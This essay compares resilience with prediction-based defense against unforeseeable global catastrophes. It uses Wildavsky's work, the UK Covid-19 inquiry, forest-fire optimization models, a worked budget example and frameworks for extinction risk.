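# Resilience versus Prediction as Strategies against Unforeseeable Catastrophes

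## The two strategies and the kinds of hazard nobody can foresee

Societies can protect themselves from disaster in two main ways. They can predict what might go wrong and prevent it, for example by building a levee along a river that floods. They can also build up resources that help in almost any emergency, such as stored food, spare hospital beds and people who are good at improvising. Most countries do both, and scholars of risk argue mainly about how much to rely on each. That question is harder to settle when the disaster could be global, and harder still when nobody has thought of it yet.

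Prediction-based defense means identifying a specific hazard in advance and building a measure against it. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock, keep essential functions going and recover, whatever caused the shock. The best-known version of this contrast comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988). Wildavsky called prediction-based defense "anticipation" and gave the example of banning the sale of a risky drug. His example of resilience was a biomedical industry inventive enough to produce new drugs when new diseases appear.

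### Wildavsky's case for resilience

Wildavsky bases his argument on how much a defender has to know. In an article on risk for Econlib, an economics website, he and Adam Wildavsky write that anticipation requires knowing the nature of the expected harm, its probability, and a remedy that works without making things worse. They judge these requirements "large, often impossibly so." Resilience requires much less foresight but many more resources that people can put to different uses. The Wildavskys name organizational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication. A society draws on these to solve problems it did not foresee.

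In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) pointed out that the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred. Guarding against every conceivable one uses up the resources people would need for the one they missed. It also concentrates the response in large organizations, whose uniform answer he thought "likely to be as wrong as it is late." He preferred to guard against the most likely and most dangerous hazards and deal with the rest as they arose. He therefore favored a variety of energy sources. Solar power is small in scale and needs no central coordination, but a change of climate or a long surge in demand might make it inadequate. Nuclear power can meet the surge but brings dangers of its own. A country with both still has one if the other fails.

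Clark (1980), in *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs*, reached a similar view through history. He treated the European witch hunts as an extreme case of searching for a hazard using a bad model. The Inquisition nearly eliminated witches, but crops kept failing. He recommended "soft-fail" strategies, judged more by how well they hold up against unknowns than by their efficiency.

Wildavsky drew on the ecologist C. S. Holling's finding that populations in harsh, variable conditions become good at absorbing extremes, while populations in mild, steady conditions keep more constant numbers but cope worse with a rare shock. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on Wildavsky's book, quotes his conclusion that "low stability seems to introduce high resilience." He applied this lesson to societies that try to suppress every disturbance.

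The same thought appears in his "rule of sacrifice," which holds that the stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks, as Short (1990) reports in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book. If a government rescues every large firm from failure, for instance, the economy loses its means of adjusting.

Wildavsky's resulting rule, in Short's paraphrase, is that a society should prefer anticipation only when it can predict change well and knows what to do about it. If either condition fails, it should rely more on resilience than on anticipation, because measures based on partial knowledge may do more harm than good and deprive people of the benefits of whatever the measures forbid.

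| | People know what to do | People do not know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Change is predictable** | Anticipation | More resilience, less anticipation |
| **Change is unpredictable** | More resilience, less anticipation | Resilience |

House fires and seasonal epidemics are examples of the mixed cases. Towns cannot predict which house will burn, but they know how to put fires out, so they keep a fire brigade and send it where it is needed. Before vaccines, people could expect a seasonal epidemic every year but had no way to stop it, so they needed the strength to get through it. An unforeseeable hazard is one whose mechanism nobody has modeled before it strikes, so it has no usable probability. It belongs in the bottom right cell, and Wildavsky's rule is to meet it with resilience.

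### Errors that leave nobody to learn

The trouble with this answer is that learning from error requires survivors. People who lose a bridge, a bank or even a city can study the loss and do better next time, but trial and error stops working after a terminal error, one that kills everyone or ends all chance of recovery. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky mocked excessive caution with a line from gangster films, in which a boss warns a henchman that his first mistake will be his last, but that warning is accurate for human extinction.

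The choice rule depends on predictability and knowledge, but not on the size of the loss. Short raised a version of this objection, writing that damage to the biosphere may be approaching a threshold past which recovery is impossible. He called the assumptions behind Wildavsky's near-universal preference for resilience "at least questionable, and at worst dangerous."

Wildavsky replied that people must sample the unknown in small doses to keep their coping mechanisms in working order. This is a good reply for epidemics, since small outbreaks are common and each one gives doctors practice, but a poor one for a hazard that has no small version or that looks harmless until it passes some threshold. He also argued from history that society has grown safer despite a steady supply of new hazards, so the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thought this went too far,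 partly because scientists had discovered many of the "new" hazards rather than introduced them, and partly because some of the gains came from active public-health monitoring, which is anticipation. The historical record is also weak evidence about unrecoverable errors, because only a society that has survived can compile one.

Wildavsky had recognized this exception ten years before *Searching for Safety*. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) considered a world so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system, and argued that people there would have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover." In *Searching for Safety*, too, Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He strongly favors resilience by default, but he never explained very clearly when the exception applies.

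The exception does not help much with hazards that nobody can foresee. Katzman (1988), reviewing the book for the *Cato Journal*, recommended anticipation for familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic, and thought that a general capacity for resilience might be better for unfamiliar ones. A hazard that is both unfamiliar and terminal is a problem for both recommendations, because nobody can predict it beforehand or learn from it afterwards.

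Wildavsky's concept of resilience combines the habit of learning from errors with the reserves that help people survive them. Nobody can learn from an error that kills everyone, but food, tools and people in a safe place can allow some to survive an error that would otherwise have done so. Because these reserves must be in place beforehand, resilience against a global catastrophe takes as much advance work as prediction-based defense, though the builders need not know which hazard they are preparing for.

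### Three grades of ignorance

How much the builders need to know depends on which information is missing. "Nobody saw it coming" can describe at least three conditions, which leave a defender with very different amounts of information.

The mildest kind of unforeseeable hazard is one whose mechanism people understand but whose date they don't know. Engineers in Christchurch, New Zealand, understood in the 1990s that an earthquake could cut the city's essential services, but they could not know when one would come. They studied the weak points and published the results in 1997, 13 years before the major earthquakes there. Patrick Helm, an official in the New Zealand prime minister's department, credits the upgrades that followed with leaving critical services undamaged or quick to restore. As Helm describes it in *Managing Extraordinary Risks*, the case is an example of prediction-based defense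 working as its advocates promise, without anyone having to forecast an earthquake.

In the middle case, people do not know the mechanism but would recognize the harm. Governments had nuclear weapons from 1945, and people argued from early on about whether they could end the world. But scientists did not describe nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and chills the land, until 1982 and 1983. Dickens (2020), in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, cites it as a danger that went unnoticed for almost 40 years. The harm would have come largely through failed harvests, which people have prepared for since they began to farm. A planner in 1960 could have stored food that would help in a nuclear winter without knowing that one was possible.

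In the deepest kind of ignorance, people can foresee neither a hazard's mechanism nor its harm. Nobody can give a present-day example, because anyone who could describe such a hazard would already have foreseen it, and past examples are only approximate. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years, meaning the risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. They would have missed nuclear weapons, because fission was not discovered until 1938, and engineered pandemics, because genetic engineering dates from the 1960s. But both kill in ways that people in 1930 already knew, by blast and fire or by infection. Artificial intelligence is a closer example. Nobody had yet invented the computer, and the harm that people now fear from AI, losing control of the future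 to something more capable than themselves, is not much like a flood, a famine or a plague.

It is debatable whether this last category contains much. Stefan Schubert, replying to Dickens, suggested that Ord's headings are broad enough to cover most possible risks, so that what remains unknown is mostly new detail within them, such as an unexpected way for AI to cause a catastrophe. Dickens had tried to build a complete list of categories and gave up after about a dozen, including molecules that jam the machinery of cells and a worldwide loss of the wish to have children. He found that categories at this level are easy to think up but contain too little detail to explain where the risk would come from or how likely it is. Schubert may be right, but such broad headings would still be of little use to a planner who needs to know what to build.

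The grades matter because different defenses work at each. If only the date is unknown, a specific measure will work, provided that people maintain it while they wait. If the mechanism is unknown but the harm is familiar, people cannot design a specific measure, but they can use a general-purpose defense, which protects against many hazards by acting on effects they share. Stored food, for example, protects against everything that ruins harvests. Helm writes that conventional risk management requires prior knowledge that a risk exists, while building generic resilience around core needs can be especially cost-effective against the countless rare risks that nobody can foresee one by one. If the harm is unfamiliar as well, the main remaining option is to keep people, supplies and knowledge in many separate places and count on the hazard not reaching all of them. Even that relies on a guess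 about how the hazard spreads, and the risk researcher Seth Baum has argued that both strategies need some information about the hazard.

### Hazards already here and hazards still to come

Dickens also divides unnoticed hazards, whatever their grade, into two kinds. Some are already possible, as nuclear winter was in 1960. Others will become possible only when somebody invents the technology behind them, as with engineered pandemics in 1930. Dickens suggests that thinking harder about possible sources of danger could reveal hazards of the first kind but probably would not help with the second.

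Humanity has lasted about 2,000 centuries, so a natural hazard that was present the whole time, even one nobody has identified, is unlikely to have a high chance of ending it in any one century. Ord has made this argument about asteroids. It doesn't apply to hazards that people created a few decades ago or have yet to create, which Ord thinks account for most of the unforeseen risk.

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates that the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unforeseen anthropogenic risks," meaning those created by humans, is about 1 in 30 over the next hundred years. He gives the same estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human goals, and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. A simple sum of the estimates in his table is about 19 percent, and unforeseen risks make up a little over a sixth of that.

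The estimate is one careful person's judgment, with no data set behind it. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, in a 2015 report that Dickens also cites, put "unknown consequences" at 0.1 percent for the same span, more than 30 times lower. Dickens argues for taking unknown risks seriously by extrapolation. The most recently discovered risks look the most dangerous, so those still undiscovered may be worse. He puts his confidence in this at no more than 50 percent, and he notes that new risks may instead look large because nobody has had time to learn how small they are. The estimate supports the modest conclusion that a defender who prepares only for the listed hazards is probably leaving out a risk of the same order as the worst on the list, though it might be much smaller.

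It also doesn't follow that money should move away from the listed hazards. Dickens thinks a large unknown risk is a reason to build general robustness, but also points out that known risks are easier to work on and that the world badly neglects them too.

### Three layers, and a protector that might run them

Researchers on extinction risk often sort defenses by the stage at which they act. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops one that has started from becoming global, and resilience, in this narrower sense, stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. For pandemics, laboratory safety is prevention, quarantine is response, and a stocked, isolated community is resilience. A catastrophe causes extinction only if all three defenses fail, so analysts can write the chance of extinction as the product of the three chances of failure.

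The layers do not correspond exactly to the two strategies. A stockpile of smallpox vaccine is a prediction-based defense, since it works against one named disease, but it is used in the response layer, after an outbreak has begun. Still, it is hard to prevent something nobody has imagined, so an unforeseeable hazard is likely to get through prevention more often than a familiar one. The response and resilience layers therefore matter more for unforeseeable hazards.

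A protective superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that is far more capable than humans, aligned with them (it pursues what they would want it to pursue), and charged with their survival. Dickens discusses a similar system, a powerful and friendly AI that might eliminate all human-made existential risks and perhaps some natural ones, bringing total existential risk close to zero. He adds that future technology may create risks that even a superintelligence could not foresee or mitigate.

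Greater intelligence would presumably reduce the deeper grades of ignorance. An AI that understood climate physics better than anyone alive in 1960 might have discovered nuclear winter before 1982. Greater intelligence would help less with terminal errors. A protective superintelligence might well survive a catastrophe that killed everyone in its charge and be able to work out exactly what it had missed, but too late to save them.

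## How prediction-based defense works and why it leaves unlisted hazards uncovered

Prediction-based defense has five steps. In a river town, someone first scans for hazards by reading old flood records and asking longtime residents. Engineers then model how much water a given amount of upstream rain brings into town. From the model and the records, they estimate how often the river will reach each height and how much damage it would do. The town builds a measure to match the estimate, such as a levee three meters high. Afterwards, someone has to monitor both the river and the levee, because levees crack and new roads upstream change how fast rain runs off.

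Each step of prediction-based defense depends on the ones before it. A mistake in estimating can be disastrous, as it was at the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose owner had prepared for a smaller tsunami than the one that hit in 2011. But if nobody notices a hazard while scanning, nobody will model it, estimate it or spend money on preparing for it. Monitoring is unlikely to reveal the omission, because people set up instruments for hazards they already have in mind.

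### Asteroids, where the steps work

Asteroid defense is probably the best case for prediction. Asteroids move by well-understood mechanics, so once astronomers have tracked one for long enough, they can calculate its path decades ahead. According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), astronomers using telescopes had found 874 near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 kilometer, the ones most likely to cause a global catastrophe, and had an estimated 50 left to find. The search for asteroids of this size was therefore about 95 percent complete.

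The asteroid catalog is much less complete for smaller asteroids that could still destroy a city. By one count, astronomers had found 11,373 asteroids wider than 140 meters, roughly 45 percent of the total, with about 14,000 left to find. In February 2026, Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defense officer, put the share at about 40 percent of some 25,000 (The Washington Times, 2026). A 2005 US law required NASA to find 90 percent of them by the end of 2020. NASA has estimated that a finished catalog would remove 99 percent of the risk from undetected asteroid impacts.

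Astronomers must also keep tracking the asteroids they find, because a newly discovered asteroid's orbit is uncertain and further observations usually rule out a collision. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter February 2026* (2026) reports 40,792 known near-Earth asteroids, with 1,905 objects on the agency's risk list.

NASA has also tested a countermeasure, deliberately crashing a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, at about 14,000 miles an hour in 2022. Astronomers found that the impact had shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which used to take 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 32 minutes. The mission's minimum goal was a change of 73 seconds. This was one test on one asteroid, and no deflection system is ready to launch, so the method would be of little use against a dangerous object found tomorrow unless the object was still some years from hitting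 Earth.

Prediction-based defense is possible against asteroids because the hazard already exists, it changes slowly, and astronomers can estimate how many objects they have missed, partly from how often their telescopes pick up ones already in the catalog. Nobody can make that kind of estimate for hazards in general.

### The influenza plan that met a coronavirus

The United Kingdom went through the same steps for pandemics and was widely thought to be among the best-prepared countries. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded in its first report, *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic."

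Officials knew about influenza and about SARS and MERS, two deadly coronavirus diseases that emerged in 2002 and 2012. The main problem came after scanning, when they turned this knowledge into scenarios. The national risk assessments grouped similar risks and gave each group one "reasonable worst case." Infectious disease had two. In the first, an influenza pandemic made half the population ill and killed 750,000 people (820,000 in the 2019 edition). In the second, a new disease other than influenza made about 2,000 people ill and killed about 200 (the 2016 edition gave a range of up to 1,000 deaths). The assessments had no scenario for a new non-influenza disease that spread as widely as pandemic influenza.

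The smaller scenario was based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. The expert committee advising the government had said that another new infectious disease was likely, but that nobody could yet say more about its likelihood or impact. Hallett judged it a significant error to base the scenario entirely on SARS, because this implied that such diseases would not spread far enough to cause a pandemic.

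The only pandemic strategy for the whole country dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would develop symptoms and that 2.5 percent of those people would die if no treatment worked, which is up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. The aim was to cope with between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. The strategy also assumed that stopping a new virus abroad or at the border would almost certainly be impossible and that local measures would do little to slow it. The government would therefore rely on voluntary compliance with its advice and encourage healthy people to carry on with normal life.

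The strategy left out nearly everything the government did in 2020. It did not mention suppression, which means pushing infections down hard enough to reverse their growth. It had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people on a mass scale, and it barely dealt with the economic and social costs of the response. The National Health Service in England had a separate program that routinely used tracing and isolation for rare and very dangerous infections. Nobody had planned to scale it up, so neither the strategy nor the program was suited to Covid-19.

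Matt Hancock, health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that planning for the wrong virus was a smaller error than planning to cope with the deaths instead of preventing them. He had an interest in saying so, and he had not changed the strategy in his year and a half in the job before the pandemic. But his reasoning seems right, since a coronavirus plan based on the same assumptions would also have been a plan for coping with mass death.

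The UK government had expected its influenza strategy to work for other diseases, and officials used the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything." Some preparations, including the stockpile of masks, were useful against Covid-19. But in a statement for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), Hallett said the government neither applied nor adapted the strategy, and eventually abandoned it.

Some government departments described Covid-19 to the inquiry as a "black swan," a catastrophe outside anyone's reasonable expectations. Hallett rejected this, writing that another coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable after SARS and MERS. The list therefore left out a hazard that its makers could have foreseen, which is a different failure from being unable to foresee it. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies secretariat, said there were so few scenarios because planning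 for many would have taken more staff and money than she had. The assessments also screened out unlikely risks, which in 2014 and 2016 meant those with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. An unforeseeable hazard cannot pass such a test because nobody can estimate its probability.

Since then the government has moved partway toward general preparation. The 2022 risk assessment includes more generic scenarios for pandemics and new diseases. Christopher Wormald, then the top civil servant in the health department, told the inquiry that the department had relied too much on plans and now focused on flexible capabilities it could combine to suit any disease. In its January 2025 response, the UK Government cited a wider review of national resilience and a single Cabinet committee for such emergencies.

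Hallett had also asked for an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness, and called this the most important of her ten recommendations. Ministers sidestepped it (Markson, 2025). In June 2025, the UK Government (2025) marked her recommendation to publish regular preparedness reports as closed. In March 2026, responding to the inquiry's second report, it promised to track its commitments on a dashboard. Scottish ministers described their own progress as strong in a July 2026 update (Scottish Government, 2026). These measures are mostly changes to committees, documents and reporting, and they don't show how well the country would cope with a disease that isn't on any list.

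### Why tuning a system to expected shocks makes it fragile

Better planners might have avoided the British mistakes, but a second problem affects even planners who do everything right with the information they have. Systems that people or evolution have tuned to perform well against expected shocks become very sensitive to shocks they were not tuned for. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle described this as "highly optimized tolerance."

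Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* uses a simple model of a forest, a 32-by-32 grid in which each site either holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. If a forester plants at random, the yield rises with density only up to a point. Past that density, the trees form one connected mass, and a single spark can burn most of them.

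A forester who knows where sparks usually land can get a much higher yield by leaving lines of empty sites as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle simulated this by adding trees one at a time, always at the site that raised the expected yield most, and reached yields above 0.9. The firebreaks crowded together where sparks were common, cutting the forest there into small patches. Where sparks were rare, the procedure left big patches, because more firebreaks there would have given up more timber than they saved.

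The forester loses this advantage if the sparks start landing somewhere else. Carlson and Doyle found that when a forest was tuned to a bell-shaped pattern of sparks, spreading the sparks evenly made large fires more common than small ones. A single tree planted in a firebreak by mistake also lets fire through. A randomly planted forest does worse on average, but neither change would alter its pattern of fire sizes because it doesn't rely on a design.

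Carlson and Doyle say that the model is not a realistic picture of forests or any other specific system. They cite power grids, computer networks and living cells as examples of the same combination of strength and fragility, but do not measure the effect in them. Britain's pandemic plan fits the model only loosely because it was hardly optimized, but its planners also concentrated on the threat they expected and left a large gap in protection against related ones.

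Some of this fragility can be removed with little loss of yield, at least in the model. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, assumed a forester who wants a high yield but also dislikes very large losses. On a 128-by-128 grid, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger dislike, while disastrous fires became much rarer. The largest patches also shrank, so they conjectured that the forest would better withstand misplaced trees and unexpected sparks. They did not test this, and they warned that the loss of yield could be larger in other models.

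### A budget with nothing for the unlisted hazard

Treating the forest as a budgeting problem makes it easier to see how much loss an unlisted hazard causes. *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, by Manning, Carlson and Doyle, gives a general version. In the simplest, one-dimensional case, the forest is a long strip. If the forester cuts r evenly spaced firebreaks across it, each fire burns a piece about 1/r as long as the strip, so doubling the firebreaks halves the loss.

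Suppose a defender divides a total budget R among several listed hazards. Hazard i has probability pᵢ, receives resources rᵢ, and causes a loss of 1/rᵢ if it strikes. The defender wants to minimize the expected loss, which is the sum of pᵢ/rᵢ over the listed hazards.

Adding a little more to hazard i reduces the expected loss at a rate of pᵢ/rᵢ². If that rate is higher for one hazard than for another, the defender can gain by moving money toward the first. At the best allocation, then, the rate has to be the same for every hazard. If pᵢ/rᵢ² is the same number for all of them, rᵢ must be proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Scaling the amounts to use up the budget gives

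rᵢ = R × √pᵢ / (sum of all the √pⱼ)

and the smallest possible expected loss is (sum of all the √pⱼ)² / R.

Manning and colleagues derive the same rule, up to constants, and extend it to forests in more dimensions, where the square root becomes a cube root or higher. They also point out that the p's can be any weights, so a defender could weight more damaging hazards more heavily.

A planner has a budget of 7 units to divide among three listed hazards with probabilities 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing it in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, gives the hazards 4, 2 and 1 units. The expected loss is the sum of each probability divided by its units, or 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07. No other division of the 7 units gives a lower expected loss from these three hazards.

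If we add a fourth hazard that is not on the list, with the same 0.04 probability as the second hazard, it gets no resources because the defender doesn't know about it. The formula would then make its loss infinite, so we cap the loss at 10. The unlisted hazard adds 0.04 × 10 = 0.40 to the expected loss, nearly six times as much as the three listed hazards together.

Suppose the defender instead moves 2 units into a general reserve, such as spare hospital capacity, trained contact tracers, or a vaccine platform that scientists can adapt to a new virus. The reserve adds 0.5 to protection against every hazard, listed or not. The defender divides the other 5 units among the listed hazards as well as possible.

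| Hazard | Probability | Protection, no reserve | Expected loss | Protection, with reserve | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.16 | 4 | 0.0400 | 3.71 | 0.0431 |
| Second | 0.04 | 2 | 0.0200 | 1.86 | 0.0215 |
| Third | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.93 | 0.0108 |
| Unlisted | 0.04 | 0 | 0.4000 | 0.50 | 0.0800 |
| **Total** | | | **0.4700** | | **0.1554** |

The expected loss from the listed hazards rises from 0.07 to about 0.075, while the loss from the unlisted hazard falls from 0.40 to 0.08. The reserve gives only a quarter as much protection against any single hazard as 2 units devoted to that hazard would. But it protects against all three listed hazards at once, so it replaces 1.5 of the 2 units of direct protection even if the unlisted hazard never occurs. With four listed hazards it would replace both units, provided that each hazard needed at least 0.5 units anyway.

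The defender needs only a rough estimate of the unlisted hazard's probability. The reserve raises expected loss on the listed hazards by about 0.0054, but it reduces the loss from 10 to 2 if the unlisted hazard occurs. It therefore lowers total expected loss when the unlisted hazard's probability exceeds 0.0054/8, or about 0.07 percent, which is far below the 4 percent in the example.

This result depends on how well the reserve works against the unlisted hazard. If it adds 0.2 to the protection instead of 0.5, the loss falls only to 5, and the break-even probability rises to about 0.11 percent. If it adds 0.1 or less, as hospital beds would against an asteroid, the loss stays at the cap of 10 and the reserve only adds cost. If the reserve worked only against the unlisted hazard, its whole cost would have to be justified there, and the break-even probability would be about 0.35 percent. Under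 these numbers, a useless reserve costs little compared with what a useful one saves, but someone still has to judge whether a given reserve would help against a hazard they can't describe.

### Prediction also finds new hazards

Defenders of prediction reply, with good reason, that scanning adds hazards to the list. Asteroid surveys have added tens of thousands of objects to the catalog, and climate scientists added nuclear winter to the known dangers of nuclear war. Hallett's criticism of the British plan was partly a call for more prediction, with a wider range of scenarios and a list that included a pandemic-scale coronavirus.

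The example supports this reply up to a point. If the defender discovers the fourth hazard and adds it to the list, the best division of the 7 units gives an expected loss of about 0.116, lower than the 0.155 with the reserve, because targeted measures are more efficient when people know where to aim them. But searching costs money and may find nothing. Suppose a search costs 1 unit. Compared with spending everything on the three listed hazards, the search is worthwhile if it has more than about a 3 percent chance of finding the fourth. To do better than the reserve, it needs about a 94 percent chance. A defender who already has the reserve and is considering a search needs about a 40 percent chance, since the reserve has already removed most of the loss that the search might prevent.

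Astronomers can reach odds like that with large asteroids, because the asteroids already exist and better telescopes will find more of them. The odds are probably much lower for hazards that depend on technology nobody has invented. Dickens doubts that more thinking would reveal hazards of this kind. Officials can also underestimate a hazard they know about. British officials had known about SARS for 17 years when Covid-19 arrived, and they had estimated that the next such disease would cause 200 deaths.

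## Defending against effects when the cause is unknown

The reserve in the budget example was worth having because it worked against every hazard, including the one nobody had listed. A real reserve can do that only if different hazards hurt people in similar ways. They often do, because human bodies have only a few basic needs. People die when they lack food, water, breathable air or shelter from extreme temperatures, or when something infects, poisons or injures them. People in cities also need things such as electricity, fuel and working supply lines. Countless events could cut off a hospital's electricity, but its generator does the same job after an ice storm, a cyberattack or a failure nobody can explain.

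Food is the clearest example on a global scale. Baum (2018), in *Resilience to Global Catastrophe*, lists nuclear war, large asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, crop diseases and abrupt warming as threats to the world's food supply. The first three would put sunlight-blocking particles into the upper atmosphere. He cites a scenario in which nuclear war between India and Pakistan cuts major crop yields by 10 to 50 percent.

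Baum describes three ways to prepare for years of bad harvests. The first is to store food. Existing stocks could feed the world for an estimated 4 to 7 months if harvests stopped. If people shared the food evenly, the same stocks would cover the gap left by a halved harvest for 8 to 14 months, or by a harvest one-tenth smaller for roughly three to six years. The second is to eat the crops that farmers now feed to animals, which at present yields could supply enough calories for four billion people. The third is to make food without sunlight, using energy from fossil fuels, nuclear power or wood. Baum finds this attractive because it could work in a catastrophe of any size without cutting into the food supply beforehand, but it may need technology and institutions that don't yet exist.

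These measures work about equally well whatever has dimmed the sun. They are less reliable against a crop disease, which could destroy the animal feed that people would otherwise eat.

### Five ways a catastrophe could reach everyone

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) apply the same reasoning to the worst case, asking how a catastrophe could kill everyone or leave survivors who could not carry on. People live all over the planet, some isolated for months at a time and some with several years of stored food, so a catastrophe is very unlikely to reach them all by chance. They sort the remaining possibilities into five classes.

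| Class | How it could end humanity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Ubiquity** | It is everywhere that people are or could plausibly be | A deadly toxin spread through the whole atmosphere |
| **Vector** | People carry it with them | A lethal disease with a long incubation period |
| **Agency** | Someone or something deliberately tries to reach everybody | A hostile group, or a machine intelligence |
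| **Habitat** | It makes the environment unable to support people | Dust from an asteroid impact that stops crops growing for years |
| **Capability** | It permanently removes an ability that a society needs | A collapse from which the survivors never rebuild |

The best general-purpose defense against a vector risk is an isolated, self-sufficient community, because the disease has to get in before it can harm the residents. Stored food helps mainly by letting them stay shut in. More grain or hospital beds elsewhere would save lives but wouldn't keep the disease from spreading.

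A self-sufficient shelter also helps against a habitat risk such as a darkened sky, because its residents can grow or make food for as long as the darkness lasts. Isolation alone would not protect them. People in a shelter stocked for a one-year epidemic could starve in a five-year winter.

Ubiquity risks are harder to defend against, because moving people elsewhere on the planet doesn't help if the danger is everywhere. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that settlements on other planets may eventually help, though they note that some scholars expect expansion into space to create dangers of its own. A sealed shelter might keep out some toxins, but only if its builders had correctly guessed what the filters would need to stop.

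An agent can find out about a defense and plan around it, so a large public grain reserve or a refuge with a well-known location becomes a target. Against such agents, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor late measures that still work after infrastructure and social order have broken down, such as underground refuges that are always occupied. These would presumably work better if they were hidden and numerous.

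Capability risks may take hundreds or thousands of years to end in extinction. Food keeps survivors alive, but they also need tools, skills and institutions to rebuild. Even these would help little if the lost capability were the willingness to change. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a social structure that cannot adapt to new circumstances, which stockpiles probably could not protect against.

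Nuclear war can belong to more than one class. If a false alarm starts a war and the smoke ruins harvests, the war is a habitat risk. If people survive the cold but never recover from the destruction, and are later killed by a disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided, it is a capability risk. A government preparing for "nuclear war" would still have to decide which of these it meant. An asteroid impact and a nuclear winter have almost nothing in common as causes, but people would need much the same food in either.

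Any hazard that could cause extinction, including one nobody has thought of, must fall into one of these classes, so a planner can look for a class that no existing defense covers. But the planner can't tell from the classes which one the next hazard will fall into, and the habitat and capability classes are so broad that a defense against one hazard may be useless against another in the same class.

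### Starting from the weak points

A defender can also begin with a society's own weaknesses, which people can inspect before any hazard strikes. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, treat existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. A hazard is an outside source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the contact between them. If the hazard is an earthquake, a town is vulnerable if its buildings would collapse and exposed if it stands in an earthquake zone. The town can strengthen its buildings without learning anything new about earthquakes.

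Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as the need for a steady supply of food and air. Others exist because nobody has built a defense, such as alternative foods for a volcanic winter. People create others through carelessness or competition, as when farmers around the world depend on a few staple crops or manufacturers put the same flawed processor chips into computers everywhere. Governments maintain some deliberately, such as nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack. Law and policy can do little about the need for air but much more about crops, chips and missiles.

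The approach Liu and colleagues take suits unforeseeable hazards because fixing one vulnerability can protect against many causes. A country that grew a wider range of crops would have some protection against a plant disease that does not exist yet. Liu and colleagues also argue that slow combinations of ordinary failures may end a civilization as surely as one spectacular event, and that a list of spectacular events will miss them. They suggest that adapting to vulnerabilities may be preferable to mitigating hazards, partly because people can do it alongside everything else.

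Liu and colleagues use their formula to organize the problem and don't put numbers into it. They accept that it matters little for the most extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the region around Earth unlivable, where people's vulnerability would make no difference. People can also overlook vulnerabilities, as they do hazards. The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which Liu and colleagues mention, were in widely used computers for many years before researchers disclosed them in 2018.

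### How governments plan by consequence

Emergency planners in the United States have used a version of this approach, called all-hazards planning, for decades. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's planning guide for state and local governments is based on the observation that emergencies with very different causes have many of the same effects. A county therefore writes one basic plan for tasks common to most disasters, such as warning, evacuating and sheltering people, and adds annexes for particular hazards.

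In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2025) took the general approach further. It had four pillars (governance, social and community, economic, and infrastructure) and warned that shocks arriving together or in quick succession could undermine the country's ability to recover. In March, the new administration issued an executive order, the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, which called for a review of infrastructure policy that would replace the all-hazards approach with a "risk-informed" one. The order also gave states, local governments and individuals a larger part in preparing. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published that June, kept the earlier title, and a release from the White House (2026) again described the aim as a "risk-informed" posture.

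There is a good argument for this change, since a county that gives every hazard equal attention wastes money on the ones that rarely happen there. The budget rule for listed hazards also gives more money to the more likely ones. But "risk-informed" planning needs a risk estimate, which an unforeseeable hazard does not have. The order's examples (cyberattacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather) are all known hazards. Unless some of the money stays in general capacity, the new approach could recreate the gap in the worked example.

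A House of Lords committee argued in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the British government could not predict every risk and should build general resilience throughout society. It asked for a chief risk officer, an office for preparedness and resilience, and much more openness about the government's risk assessments. The government's Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 commits ministers to keep assessing the country's resilience, help the whole of society prepare, and strengthen the public bodies that respond to emergencies.

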